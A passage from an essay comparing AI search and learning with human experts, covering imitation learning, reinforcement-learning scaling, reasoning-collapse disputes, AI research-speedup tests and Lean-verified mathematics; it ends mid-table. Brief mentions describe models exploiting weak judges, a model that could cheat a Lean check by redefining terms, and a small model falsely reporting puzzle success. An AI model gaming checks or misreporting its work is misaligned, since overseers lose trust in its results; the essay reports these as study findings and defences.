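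The expert in the maze test was a standard search program that gives priority to squares closer to the exit. The learner learned from the expert's searches only on 11-by-11 mazes, then trained itself on larger ones. In an example 31-by-31 maze, the expert explored 333 squares before reaching the exit, the learner explored 252, and a network that had imitated the expert directly on mazes of that size explored 271. The learner also explored fewer squares on average than either of them at the larger sizes. It had therefore improved on the search it copied, which contradicts the copying limit.

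The method also worked on harder problems. One task was to plan a safe path around obstacles, and the learner was given solutions from Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, only for paths with 10 points. On paths with 14 points, with both allowed to explore the same number of possibilities, Gurobi's result was about 50% further from the best possible one than the learner's.

These experts are general-purpose programs, and the distance rule in the maze is very simple, so a human specialist would probably be much harder to improve on. The theory also assumes that the learner's search always contains the path the expert would have taken, which won't be true of every problem. In the maze, a network that copied the expert and then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning did worse than the distance rule, because it received a reward only at the exit.

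### The Diligent Learner

Song and colleagues had records of the expert's search to begin with. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, ask what a learner can do when it has only finished solutions. Their example is a proof that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ without common factors satisfy

$$a^2 + b^2 = 6c^2$$

A solver might begin by comparing the sizes of the two sides and get stuck in one of the cases. It might then check whether each side is odd or even, and find no contradiction when $a$ and $b$ are both odd. Comparing remainders after dividing by 3 works. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, and $a$ and $b$ can't both be multiples of 3, so the left side leaves a remainder of 1 or 2, while the right side leaves 0. A textbook would print only this last argument, so a model trained on textbooks would have no examples of giving up on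 an idea and trying another.

The method Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose, the Diligent Learner, explores one line of reasoning at a time and backs up when it fails. It requires three things:

- a validator that can tell whether a complete line of reasoning is correct
- a probability of at least some fixed value, $\gamma$, that the model proposes a correct next step
- the ability to learn, after a failure, to return to the last point from which a solution is still possible

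Under these conditions, they prove that the method learns efficiently from finished solutions, and that existing training methods can fail on some of the same problems. The coin-tosser in the maze shows why backing up helps. It picks the right turn half the time, so $\gamma$ is 0.5, and it needs an average of 1,024 complete walks to get through ten forks. If it noticed each wrong turn at once and went back to the same fork, it would need an average of two tries per fork, or 20 in total. For $T$ steps, starting over each time takes about $1/\gamma^T$ complete attempts, while backing up takes about $T/\gamma$ single steps. With $\gamma = 0.05$ and ten steps, starting over takes about 10 trillion attempts and backing up takes about 200 steps.

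Wrong turns usually become apparent later than that, so it matters where the search returns to. If the coin-tosser goes wrong at the third fork and notices at the seventh, going back to the sixth leaves it in the wrong part of the maze, and going back to the entrance wastes the two turns it got right.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's assumption about $\gamma$, which they call mild, may not hold for current models. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) measures $\gamma$ on puzzles in which the model reconstructs a logical circuit one step at a time. Without tools, the chance of a correct next step collapsed as the circuits got deeper. Letting the model run programs that tracked its progress could prevent the decline.

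In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) turned the theory into a training method. A small model first learns from finished solutions. It then explores, a validator marks which branches fail, and the model trains on examples of when to continue and where to back up. In the main test, the model had to cross a network of points while seeing only the exits from its current point. A 600-million-parameter Qwen model trained only on finished paths succeeded 3.8% of the time. Training on failed branches as well raised its success rate to 76.5% and cut its average number of actions from 24 to about 11. The reference solutions averaged five actions.

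The same method raised the score on small Sudoku puzzles from 65% to 82%. When the model backed up, the system deleted the failed branch from its text, so the model was likely to repeat the mistake. Leaving a short note about what had failed improved the results. Patel's model lacked such a record. More training on failures made the model better at choosing where to back up but usually made it solve fewer puzzles.

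These experiments make the theory more credible, but they used small puzzles with exact validators, and Beresnev and colleagues did not compare the trained model's search with an expert's. The proof doesn't show that a machine will surpass experts either, because nobody knows how large $\gamma$ is for problems that no expert can solve. The premise behind Timbers's argument has the same gap. Buckman's condition that success must be clear also still applies, because the method relies on a validator.

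### Positions examined in chess

AlphaZero provides the best-known evidence about gain per step. In its 2017 match, it examined 80 thousand positions per second and Stockfish examined 70 million, about 875 times as many. With a minute per move, that comes to 4.8 million positions against 4.2 billion. AlphaZero won the match without losing a game, so each position it examined contributed far more to its choice of move. (Its neural network also does much more computation per position, so the advantage per unit of computation is smaller.)

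Stockfish is the wrong opponent for testing Buckman's claim, however, because human experts examine very few positions. In research published in the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move. Grandmasters considered only dozens of positions, about as many as clearly weaker players, but chose better moves. These counts probably leave out positions that the players dismissed instantly. DeepMind's announcement of AlphaZero gives a higher figure for grandmasters, hundreds of positions per move. Even by that figure, AlphaZero examined thousands of times as many positions in the 2017 match as a grandmaster would, so it could have won because it searched more than a human expert does.

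Ruoss and colleagues' tournament gives a fairer comparison. Their student network evaluated each legal move once, typically about 30 evaluations, and reached a grandmaster-level rating in fast games against people. In games between programs, Leela with 400 simulations per move was rated 559 points above the student, which means an expected score of about 96% against it. So a program trained on its own games can probably play much better than a grandmaster while examining roughly as many positions. The evidence is indirect, because Leela didn't play people in this tournament and the student earned its rating in fast games, where people play worse. But the difference is large, and Leela's way of searching didn't come from copying human players.

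Self-play trains a program on a reward, so the program can learn to favour moves that strong players would dismiss if those moves lead to better results, whereas a program trained to copy an expert considers only the moves that expert would. After enough rounds of self-play, the program can gain more per step than any expert.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, or about 20 million scored games going by its average speed. A person who played 20 games a day for 20 years would play 146,000. People also learn from books and teachers, so the comparison isn't exact, but AlphaZero clearly learned much less from each game than a strong human player does. Its results in chess therefore contradict the copying limit but fit the learning limit.

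How much a machine learns per trial isn't fixed, though. AlphaEvolve needed thousands of proposals where its predecessor had needed millions, partly because its language models were better. A model that has read a great deal about a subject starts with much of the kind of knowledge that AlphaZero had to discover. In the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on most of the levels it completed, so machines can already match ordinary people at some tasks that require learning from few actions. This doesn't show whether they can match experts, because ARC-AGI-3 has no experts and its games are quick to simulate. A direct test of the learning limit would give a specialist and a model the same 50 laboratory experiments to plan and compare their progress at the end.

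### How well language models search

Tests with a small number of tries suggest that many language models are poor searchers. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, gave models three tasks with a fixed number of queries. Each task has a tempting but mediocre solution that is easy to find and a much better one that takes more exploring:

- In HillSearch, the model picks numbers from 0 to 10 and learns the height of a hidden curve at each. The curve has seven low hills and one tall, narrow peak.
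- In TreeSearch, the model explores a branching set of points with hidden rewards. Some branches start well and then stop improving, while others start badly and end well.
- In MaxSatSearch, the model sets 15 switches on or off and learns how many hidden conditions it has met. One condition involves four switches and counts 80 times out of 120.

For each task, the researchers also wrote a few-line program that explores at random for a while and then concentrates on what has worked. The table gives average scores with 48 queries, where 1 is the best possible.

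| Searcher | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The models tended to settle too early. In one failed HillSearch run, Qwen2.5-7B spread out its first six queries and spent the other 42 near low hills. In MaxSatSearch, it changed only a few switches at a time. The model can learn almost nothing about the most valuable condition from small changes, because the condition counts only when all four of its switches are right. A random setting meets it one time in 16. The simple program tries 24 random settings before making small changes, so it has a 79% chance of meeting the condition by then. The research agents in the study by Kirgis and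 colleagues similarly dropped good ideas after small, weak tests.

Splitting the 48 queries into four separate runs of 12 raised GPT-5's TreeSearch score from 0.63 to 0.94. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that a single run of 48 with good judgement could do at least as well, so the model evidently wasn't using its queries well. But splitting slightly lowered GPT-5's MaxSatSearch score.

Regular summaries of the search also helped, as a clear record did in the puzzle experiments. With six summaries, Qwen2.5-7B's HillSearch score rose from 0.33 to 0.62. The summaries drew only on what the model had already found, but they listed the gaps it hadn't explored and included a question about whether it might be stuck.

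The study has important limits. It ran GPT-5 only with minimal reasoning, and stronger models have appeared since. Medium reasoning didn't help GPT-5-mini, but that is weak evidence about the largest models. The researchers chose the simple programs knowing where the traps were. They didn't give the tasks to people, so the results don't show whether experts would search any better.

Searching faster would have helped the models in the study very little. When JafariRaviz and colleagues raised the number of queries, the simple programs improved much more than Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5-mini did. A model that has stopped exploring after six queries will mostly use extra ones to search more closely around the same low local maximum.

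## How many steps of search can be run, and what they buy

A searcher that uses its steps well will get further with more of them. We can fit more search into a month by making each step faster, running more attempts in parallel, or letting each attempt run longer. But a thousand slow attempts in parallel are a poor substitute for one fast attempt, because they can't use each other's results until they finish.

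### Parallel attempts and successive rounds

If a model learns from an attempt only after the attempt ends, 30 days (720 hours) allow 90 rounds of learning with eight-hour attempts, or 43,200 with one-minute attempts. A laboratory with 1,000 machines could complete 90,000 eight-hour attempts in the same month, but still in only 90 rounds.

Suppose a project needs 20 discoveries, each of which builds on the one before, and an attempt at the next discovery succeeds 5% of the time. A single agent (a model that carries out a task by itself) needs 400 attempts on average, which take about 133 days at eight hours each. A thousand agents that share their results will almost certainly make one discovery per round, so they finish in 20 rounds, or just under a week. A million agents also need 20 rounds. But a single agent whose attempts take one minute each finishes in 6 hours and 40 minutes on average.

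R1-Zero trained for 10,400 rounds of 512 attempts each, and each round took a little over a minute. If each attempt took eight hours, the same number of rounds would take nine and a half years, however many processors DeepSeek used. Larger groups of attempts make each update more reliable, which might reduce the number of rounds needed, but a single huge update can't replace a long series of them.

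Making steps faster has a limit too. Suppose an eight-hour attempt consists of two hours of writing code and six hours of running an experiment. If a machine writes the code in two minutes, the attempt still takes just over six hours, and a month has room for 119 attempts instead of 90. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can get. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives another example from within the company, where its models now write code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck.

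The number of copies will probably grow much faster than the speed of slow experiments. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once, using leading models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

### What extra attempts buy

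By the same reasoning as in Jones's random-number model, a searcher that submits the best of 100 independent attempts beats one that submits the best of 10 about 91% of the time, a lead of 400 Elo points. Independent sampling gains exactly 400 Elo per tenfold increase in computation on any task, so *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this rate as a baseline. An agent that learns from its earlier steps should gain more.

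The yardstick also suggests when to stop a long attempt and start again. Lengthening an attempt is the better use of computation as long as it gains more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in length. Once it gains less, it is better to start new attempts, provided there is a way to pick out the best result.

The number of fresh attempts needed rises quickly as problems get harder. If a single attempt succeeds one time in 10 on one problem, one in 1,000 on another and one in 100,000 on a third, a model needs about 7, 700 and 70,000 attempts for an even chance of solving each. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes how, once a model has solved the easy problems, each new one often takes exponentially more computation, so the model's score appears to plateau at any practical budget.

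Some problems also need their steps done in order. In an easy sudoku, a solver can fill many cells independently, but in a hard one the value of one cell depends on another. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that for a class of such problems only more sequential computation helps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports an experiment that fits this, in which Gemma 3, a Google model, carried out a long task turn by turn. One version reasoned before each answer. Another took a majority vote among several immediate answers, using the same number of tokens on average. Voting helped only slightly, far less than reasoning did, but earlier studies had found it highly competitive in mathematics.

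Longer reasoning doesn't always help either. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that it brought no improvement, or even made results worse, on questions that depend on knowing facts. A model that never learned the year of a battle can't work it out by reasoning for longer, and the extra reasoning may lead it to a wrong answer.

### Ord's estimate of the returns

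In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the returns to computation during answering and during training. He worked mainly from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show AIME scores over a hundredfold increase in computation. More computation while answering raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%.

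On each chart the score rises by a roughly constant number of points, $b$, for every tenfold increase in computation. The increase needed to gain $\Delta S$ points is therefore

$$\text{factor} = 10^{\Delta S / b}$$

For answering, $b$ is 30, so a gain of 60 points takes a factor of 10² = 100. Ord takes the slope for training to be half as steep, which makes $b$ equal to 15 and the factor 10⁴ = 10,000. That figure is rounded, and using 33% and 66% exactly gives $b$ = 16.5 and a factor of about 4,300. A later OpenAI chart, which shows o1 and o3 rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training, gives a factor of about 7,400.

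By this rule, matching the gain from using $x$ times as many reasoning tokens takes $x^2$ times as much reinforcement learning. Ten times as much reinforcement learning should therefore improve performance about as much as using three times as many tokens. Ord found that o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, matched o1's performance using about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but the amount of reinforcement learning it had is a guess.

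The gain from 20% to 80% is common but far from universal. Ord notes that some models level off below 80% and others improve more slowly. The preview version of o3 gained only 12 points on ARC-AGI-1 when given more than 100 times as much computation.

The exchange rate matters because a company pays for training once, but pays for longer answers every time someone asks a question. Reinforcement learning was also very cheap at first. In Ord's example, if it starts at 1% of the cost of pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by only about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point, and that one or two more jumps in reasoning ability would use up the cheap gains.

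He also estimated that reinforcement learning would need to increase a millionfold to match the hundredfold increase in pretraining between one generation of GPT models and the next. This estimate is much less certain. It assumes that a hundred times as much training helps as much as about 1,000 times as much computation while answering, and then squares the 1,000. He cites Jones among his sources, but Jones's ratio in Hex was 15 for each tenfold increase in training, or 225 for a hundredfold increase. Squaring 225 gives about 50,000 instead of a million.

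### Turning longer reasoning into training data

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's argument but doubts that long answers will stay expensive. Once a strong model has produced good reasoning, developers can train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate it. The expensive search then happens once, and the smaller model can draw on its results for every later question. AlphaZero was likewise trained on the results of its own search over chess moves, and the Qwen models trained to imitate stronger reasoners solved many problems that their base models had missed in 1,024 attempts.

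Suppose a company uses 100 times the usual computation to search for an answer to each of a million questions, then trains the model on the correct answers. If the new model does as well as the long search with the usual amount of computation, each later question takes a hundredth of the computation that the search would have needed. After about a million more questions, the company has saved as much computation as it used on the original searches, not counting the training itself. This requires a way to recognise correct answers, and it can't help with questions that the long search also fails to answer.

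Shorter reasoning, cheaper models and better chips all reduce the cost of a given result. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach about the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given result generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold per year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in the cost of answering would be offset in two to three years. The true fall may be slower, because small models trained by imitation tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work.

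Ord's slope for training may be too pessimistic as well. He estimated it from charts with few data points, and OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget. The ScaleRL recipe of Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of ordinary GRPO on comparable tests, though with far less computation than o1 or o3. If $b$ doubled from 15 to 30, the factor of 10,000 would fall to 100, so the estimate is too sensitive to the training recipe to support precise forecasts.

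Another objection came from a commenter on *How well does RL scale?* (2025), an online version of Ord's paper, who argued that an exchange rate leaves out the main purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to raise the level at which longer answers stop helping. The commenter said an early model might fail at a task even with a million times the computation. Ord replied that most of the benefit still comes from letting models use longer chains of thought, so developers pay for both the training and the longer answers. Epoch AI agrees that training makes new tasks possible and that these tasks usually need long answers.

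A larger task should take more computation. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from using more computation on the same task. If a model uses 40 times as many tokens on a week of work as on an hour of work, it hasn't become less efficient, since a person would also need 40 times as long.

### What the 2026 data add

Companies keep their training curves confidential, so no public data from 2026 repeat Ord's comparison on a leading model. The closest substitute is the set of runs by Cheng and colleagues, where the straight line that Ord assumed fitted about as well as an S-shaped curve. But those runs used small models, and the fits describe returns to training, so they don't test his exchange rate between training and computation while answering.

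*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate change predictably with the amount of training computation. A developer who increases the computation but leaves these settings alone will therefore get a flatter curve than necessary. This supports Epoch AI's suspicion that the early slopes could have been steeper, but doesn't show by how much.

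Overall progress had not slowed by the autumn of 2026. On Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmarks, Claude Mythos 5.1 stood above the company's long-term trend by about as much as other recent Mythos models. This is weak evidence against Ord, because he allowed for another jump or two and because the index doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of pretraining, better data or longer answers.

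### What a long attempt teaches

When an attempt ends in a pass or a fail, its score carries at most one bit of information. If the chance of success is $p$, the average information is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit when $p$ is one half but only 0.08 bits when $p$ is 1%. Ninety eight-hour attempts with even odds therefore provide 90 bits in a month, and with odds of one in 100 they provide about 7. One-minute attempts with even odds provide 43,200. Pretraining is far richer, because every token in the text tests a prediction. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information for the same amount of computation.

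This doesn't by itself explain Ord's flatter slope. Another commenter on his post pointed out that if one method needs 10,000 times as much computation as another at every level, its curve moves sideways on a logarithmic chart but keeps the same slope. The slope changes only if the information per unit of computation falls during training.

It does fall if attempts keep getting longer. R1-Zero's answers grew from about 500 to about 9,000 tokens over some 8,000 training steps, by Ord's reading of the R1 paper. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, the total computation after $n$ steps is proportional to

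$$1 + 2 + \dots + n \approx \frac{n^2}{2}$$

so 100 times the computation buys only ten times as many steps. If ability rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, each tenfold increase in computation then brings half the gain it would with attempts of constant length. This could account for Ord's factor of two, although he was unsure of the argument himself. In the runs by Cheng and colleagues, later steps also took more computation because answers got longer.

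An agent learns more when its work is scored along the way. An agent trying to speed up a program, for example, can time it every 15 minutes and get 32 measurements in eight hours. Each measurement can also carry more information than a pass or fail. One that distinguishes 1,000 equally likely values carries about 10 bits. In practice, the information in successive measurements overlaps, because a program that is fast at one measurement is usually still fast at the next.

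Where no such measurement exists, a second network can learn to estimate the chance of success from an unfinished attempt. AlphaZero's value network does this for chess positions. Suppose an attempt at a research task starts with an estimated 40% chance of success. The estimate rises to 45% after the agent makes a plan, then falls to 10% after it chooses a data set, and the attempt eventually fails. R1-Zero's method would make every token of the attempt less likely, including those in the good plan. With the estimates, training can instead reward the plan for the 5-point rise and penalise the choice of data for the 35-point fall.

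Such estimates can also save time. If reliable estimates let a laboratory abandon three quarters of its eight-hour attempts after an hour, the average attempt takes 2.75 hours, and the laboratory can run about 260 attempts a month instead of 90. But the estimates add no new evidence about the world, because the second network learned to make them from the final results of earlier attempts. Where there are few such results, it will often be wrong. DeepSeek found such a network hard to train for R1, and a policy that trains against a faulty network can learn to exploit it, as models did with weak judges.

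### The dispute over collapse on harder puzzles

More steps help only if the model can keep a long attempt on track. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) argued that reasoning models fail at this abruptly, based on tests with puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of $N$ disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^N - 1$ moves, or 255 for eight disks.

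The models solved the Tower of Hanoi with small stacks but failed at around eight disks, where they made illegal moves or repeated positions. They also wrote fewer tokens on puzzles that were too hard for them. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a limit on the models' reasoning.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributes the models' failures to the required answer format. Listing every move in the Tower of Hanoi takes a very long answer, though each move is easy to choose. When several models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, were asked instead for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, nearly all the programs were correct, and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens. The comment calls this test preliminary. The test also doesn't show whether the models could carry out the procedure themselves, and they may have recalled the program, since many textbooks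 include one for this puzzle.

A small, constant error rate per move could explain much of the Hanoi result. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles when it sampled its answers in the usual way. A player with a 0.67% chance of getting each of the 255 moves wrong would have the same success rate. That player would solve about 43% of seven-disk puzzles and only 3% of nine-disk ones. R1 collapsed at nine disks, which could have happened even if its ability to choose the next move stayed the same.

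The other puzzles are harder to explain this way. In River Crossing, where a boat ferries people across under certain restrictions, models already failed on a version with an 11-move solution. A player would have to get about one move in three wrong for the success rate over 11 moves to fall to 1%. Shojaee and colleagues also turned off random sampling in R1, and the collapse remained. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the larger River Crossing puzzles had no solution. That was a serious flaw, but it can't explain failure on a puzzle with a known 11-move solution.

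So the critics are probably right about the Tower of Hanoi, while some of the failures on shorter puzzles look like real weaknesses of early 2025 models. Neither result is evidence that human ability sets the limit. People would also make mistakes reciting 255 moves, and they would normally use a board or write a program.

Evidence about later models is thinner. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes Qwen3-4B, a small model, attempting seven disks with its reasoning mode off. The model made 22 correct moves, broke a rule on the 23rd, and reported success after 63, although the shortest solution takes 127. Leading models have since become much better at long tasks. Anthropic reports that METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon on software tasks at no less than 16 hours. But models can run programs and check their work on those tasks, so the estimate doesn't show how well the model would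 do on long puzzles by reasoning alone.

### Models and experts given more time

The comparison between models and experts also depends on how much time each side gets. In 2024, METR's RE-Bench compared them on seven AI research tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but their gain from each step shrank so quickly that the experts overtook them within eight hours.

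Models have become much better at this kind of work since then. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small language model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing every correctness check. The model edits the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

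These figures are Anthropic's measurements of its own models. The company later found that the test had run on different types of processor, which affected the timings, and it repeated the test on fixed hardware in June 2026.

| Model | Speed-up first published | Speed-up in the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.1 | 30.8 |
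| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8 | 50.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.4 | 60.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 32.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 69.6 |

The essay's 52 for Mythos Preview lies between the two values in the table. The improvement over Opus 4 is between 14- and 17-fold in every version, so the hardware problem has little effect on it.

The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as the gain to expect in real training. Measured in doublings, the researcher's fourfold speed-up is two and Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up is 5.7, nearly three times as many. The human figure covers only eight hours of work, so it doesn't show how far an expert would get in a month. Mythos 5 reached a 431-fold speed-up on a related task, speeding up a low-level routine, where Anthropic equates 200-fold with eight hours of human work and 300-fold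 with 40 hours.

Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, because it typically judged its result good enough after one round of follow-up improvements and stopped. Its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7, so it had much the same ability but used fewer steps. Apart from this case, the published results don't show how many experiments each model ran, so we can't tell whether a model did better because it searched faster or because it gained more from each step.

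Anthropic also gave a group of agents the open research problem of whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents worked in parallel, shared their findings, and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computation. If the two people worked 40 hours each, the agents used ten times as many hours. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

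All of these tasks have a clear score that an agent can check repeatedly. The evidence is more mixed for work where researchers have to judge what to try. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked models to suggest a next step. A judge model that was shown how the work turned out rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

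METR tested the later Mythos 5.1 before its release and came to a similar view, which Anthropic published. The model did especially well on tasks with a clear, continuous measure of success and plentiful feedback, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. METR thought the model's training might have targeted such tasks. The model was still below expert level at open-ended research and at assessing arguments. METR suspects that feedback in much real AI research is less frequent and more expensive than in these tests.

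In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tested six models on work from its own office and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two highest-ranked models on its capabilities index.

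## Mathematics as a test of the arguments

Mathematics is the strongest available test of Timbers's argument. Attempting a proof requires no laboratory, a program can check a formal proof completely, and there are plenty of open problems. A correct proof of an open problem goes beyond what anyone has done before, unlike a perfect exam score. AlphaEvolve's records also go beyond earlier results, but most open problems require a general proof rather than an object that a program can score.

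Mathematics is a weaker test of Buckman's argument because it meets both of his conditions, so he would expect search to surpass experts there. The results can still show how much search each success took.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its main library, Mathlib, contains standard definitions and theorems. Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers, $a$ and $b$, is even. By definition, a number is even if it equals $r + r$ for some whole number $r$. The proof takes three steps:

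1. Because $a$ and $b$ are even, write $a = m + m$ and $b = n + n$.
2. Propose $r = m + n$.
3. Show that $(m + m) + (n + n) = (m + n) + (m + n)$, which follows by rearranging.

Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, and after each accepted step it displays what is left to prove. When nothing is left, a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof against fixed logical rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed first.

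A model may find a correct argument and still fail a test that requires a proof in Lean, because formal proofs can be enormous. An OpenAI model settled a famous question of Erdős about points at equal distances with an 18-page proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Mathlib lacked.

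The kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the statement in the file. A person still has to confirm that this statement is the intended one. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If someone overlooks this when translating the claim that 5 is the only solution of $x - 5 = 0$, Lean will accept a disproof with $x = 3$, which is valid but refutes a different claim. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that such a mistake causes no visible failure and yields a true theorem, but not the intended one.

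The original question can also be ambiguous. Erdős problem 741 asks about the "density" of a set of numbers, which has several definitions. An AI agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version remains open, as Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

A model could also cheat by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, or by adding the conjecture as an assumption. Adamczewski and Bloom use a program called Comparator to prevent this. It checks the statement and every definition it depends on against a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

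### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that treats a Lean proof much like a one-player game. The position is what is left to prove, a move is the next step, and the player wins when nothing is left. Like AlphaZero, the system searches through possible moves and learns from the results. Lean rejects invalid steps immediately, which removes one of the difficulties that tree search had with R1's ordinary text. But Lean doesn't show whether a valid step is useful, so AlphaProof has to learn which steps tend to lead to a proof.

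AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponents improved as it did, but a theorem prover needs a supply of statements to prove. DeepMind had a version of its Gemini model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Wrong translations do less harm in training than in a published result, because a mistranslated statement is still a definite problem that the system can learn from by proving or disproving it.

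AlphaProof can also train on a hard problem while trying to solve it. Particle.news' *Nature Publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind’s Verifiable Math AI Behind IMO Silver-Level Score* describes how it generates many variants of the problem and learns from its attempts at them. Success on easier variants can make a proof of the original much more likely, just as practice on short mazes helps the coin-tosser.

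At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved another, which brought the combined score to the level of a silver medal, below the best students. The students had two sessions of four and a half hours, while AlphaProof needed several days of computation, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025).

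### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a benchmark of math problems with known answers. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier with 50 problems in July 2025. It was 48% in May 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September. Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

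The September score comes from a different set of problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* introduced a corrected set of 43 problems, in an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the answer key had been wrong for 42% of Tier 4, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the original set, and 48% would have been close to the maximum. The share of wrong answers in Tier 4 was probably smaller, because some errors may have affected only the wording, and the 42% covers the easier tiers too. Some of the jump from 48% to 97.6% may still be due to the correction, but the rise from 5% to 48% came before it.

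Apparent limits on what models can solve can change quickly. In an earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI pooled 127 runs of GPT-5 and other models on 290 problems. The models solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch AI estimated that this share would probably level off below 70% with more runs. That estimate may well have been right for those models, but it did not predict what their successors could do.

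### Epoch AI's 68 open problems

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems that vary widely in difficulty. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a catalogue of them, and 652 were still open in August 2026. For Epoch AI's next test, Bloom chose 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. Models had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, without internet access or human help, and stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours.

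GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, one in 15 hours and the other in 16. The other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Astra solved five problems across all attempts, which cost over $220,000 in computation.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Price of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
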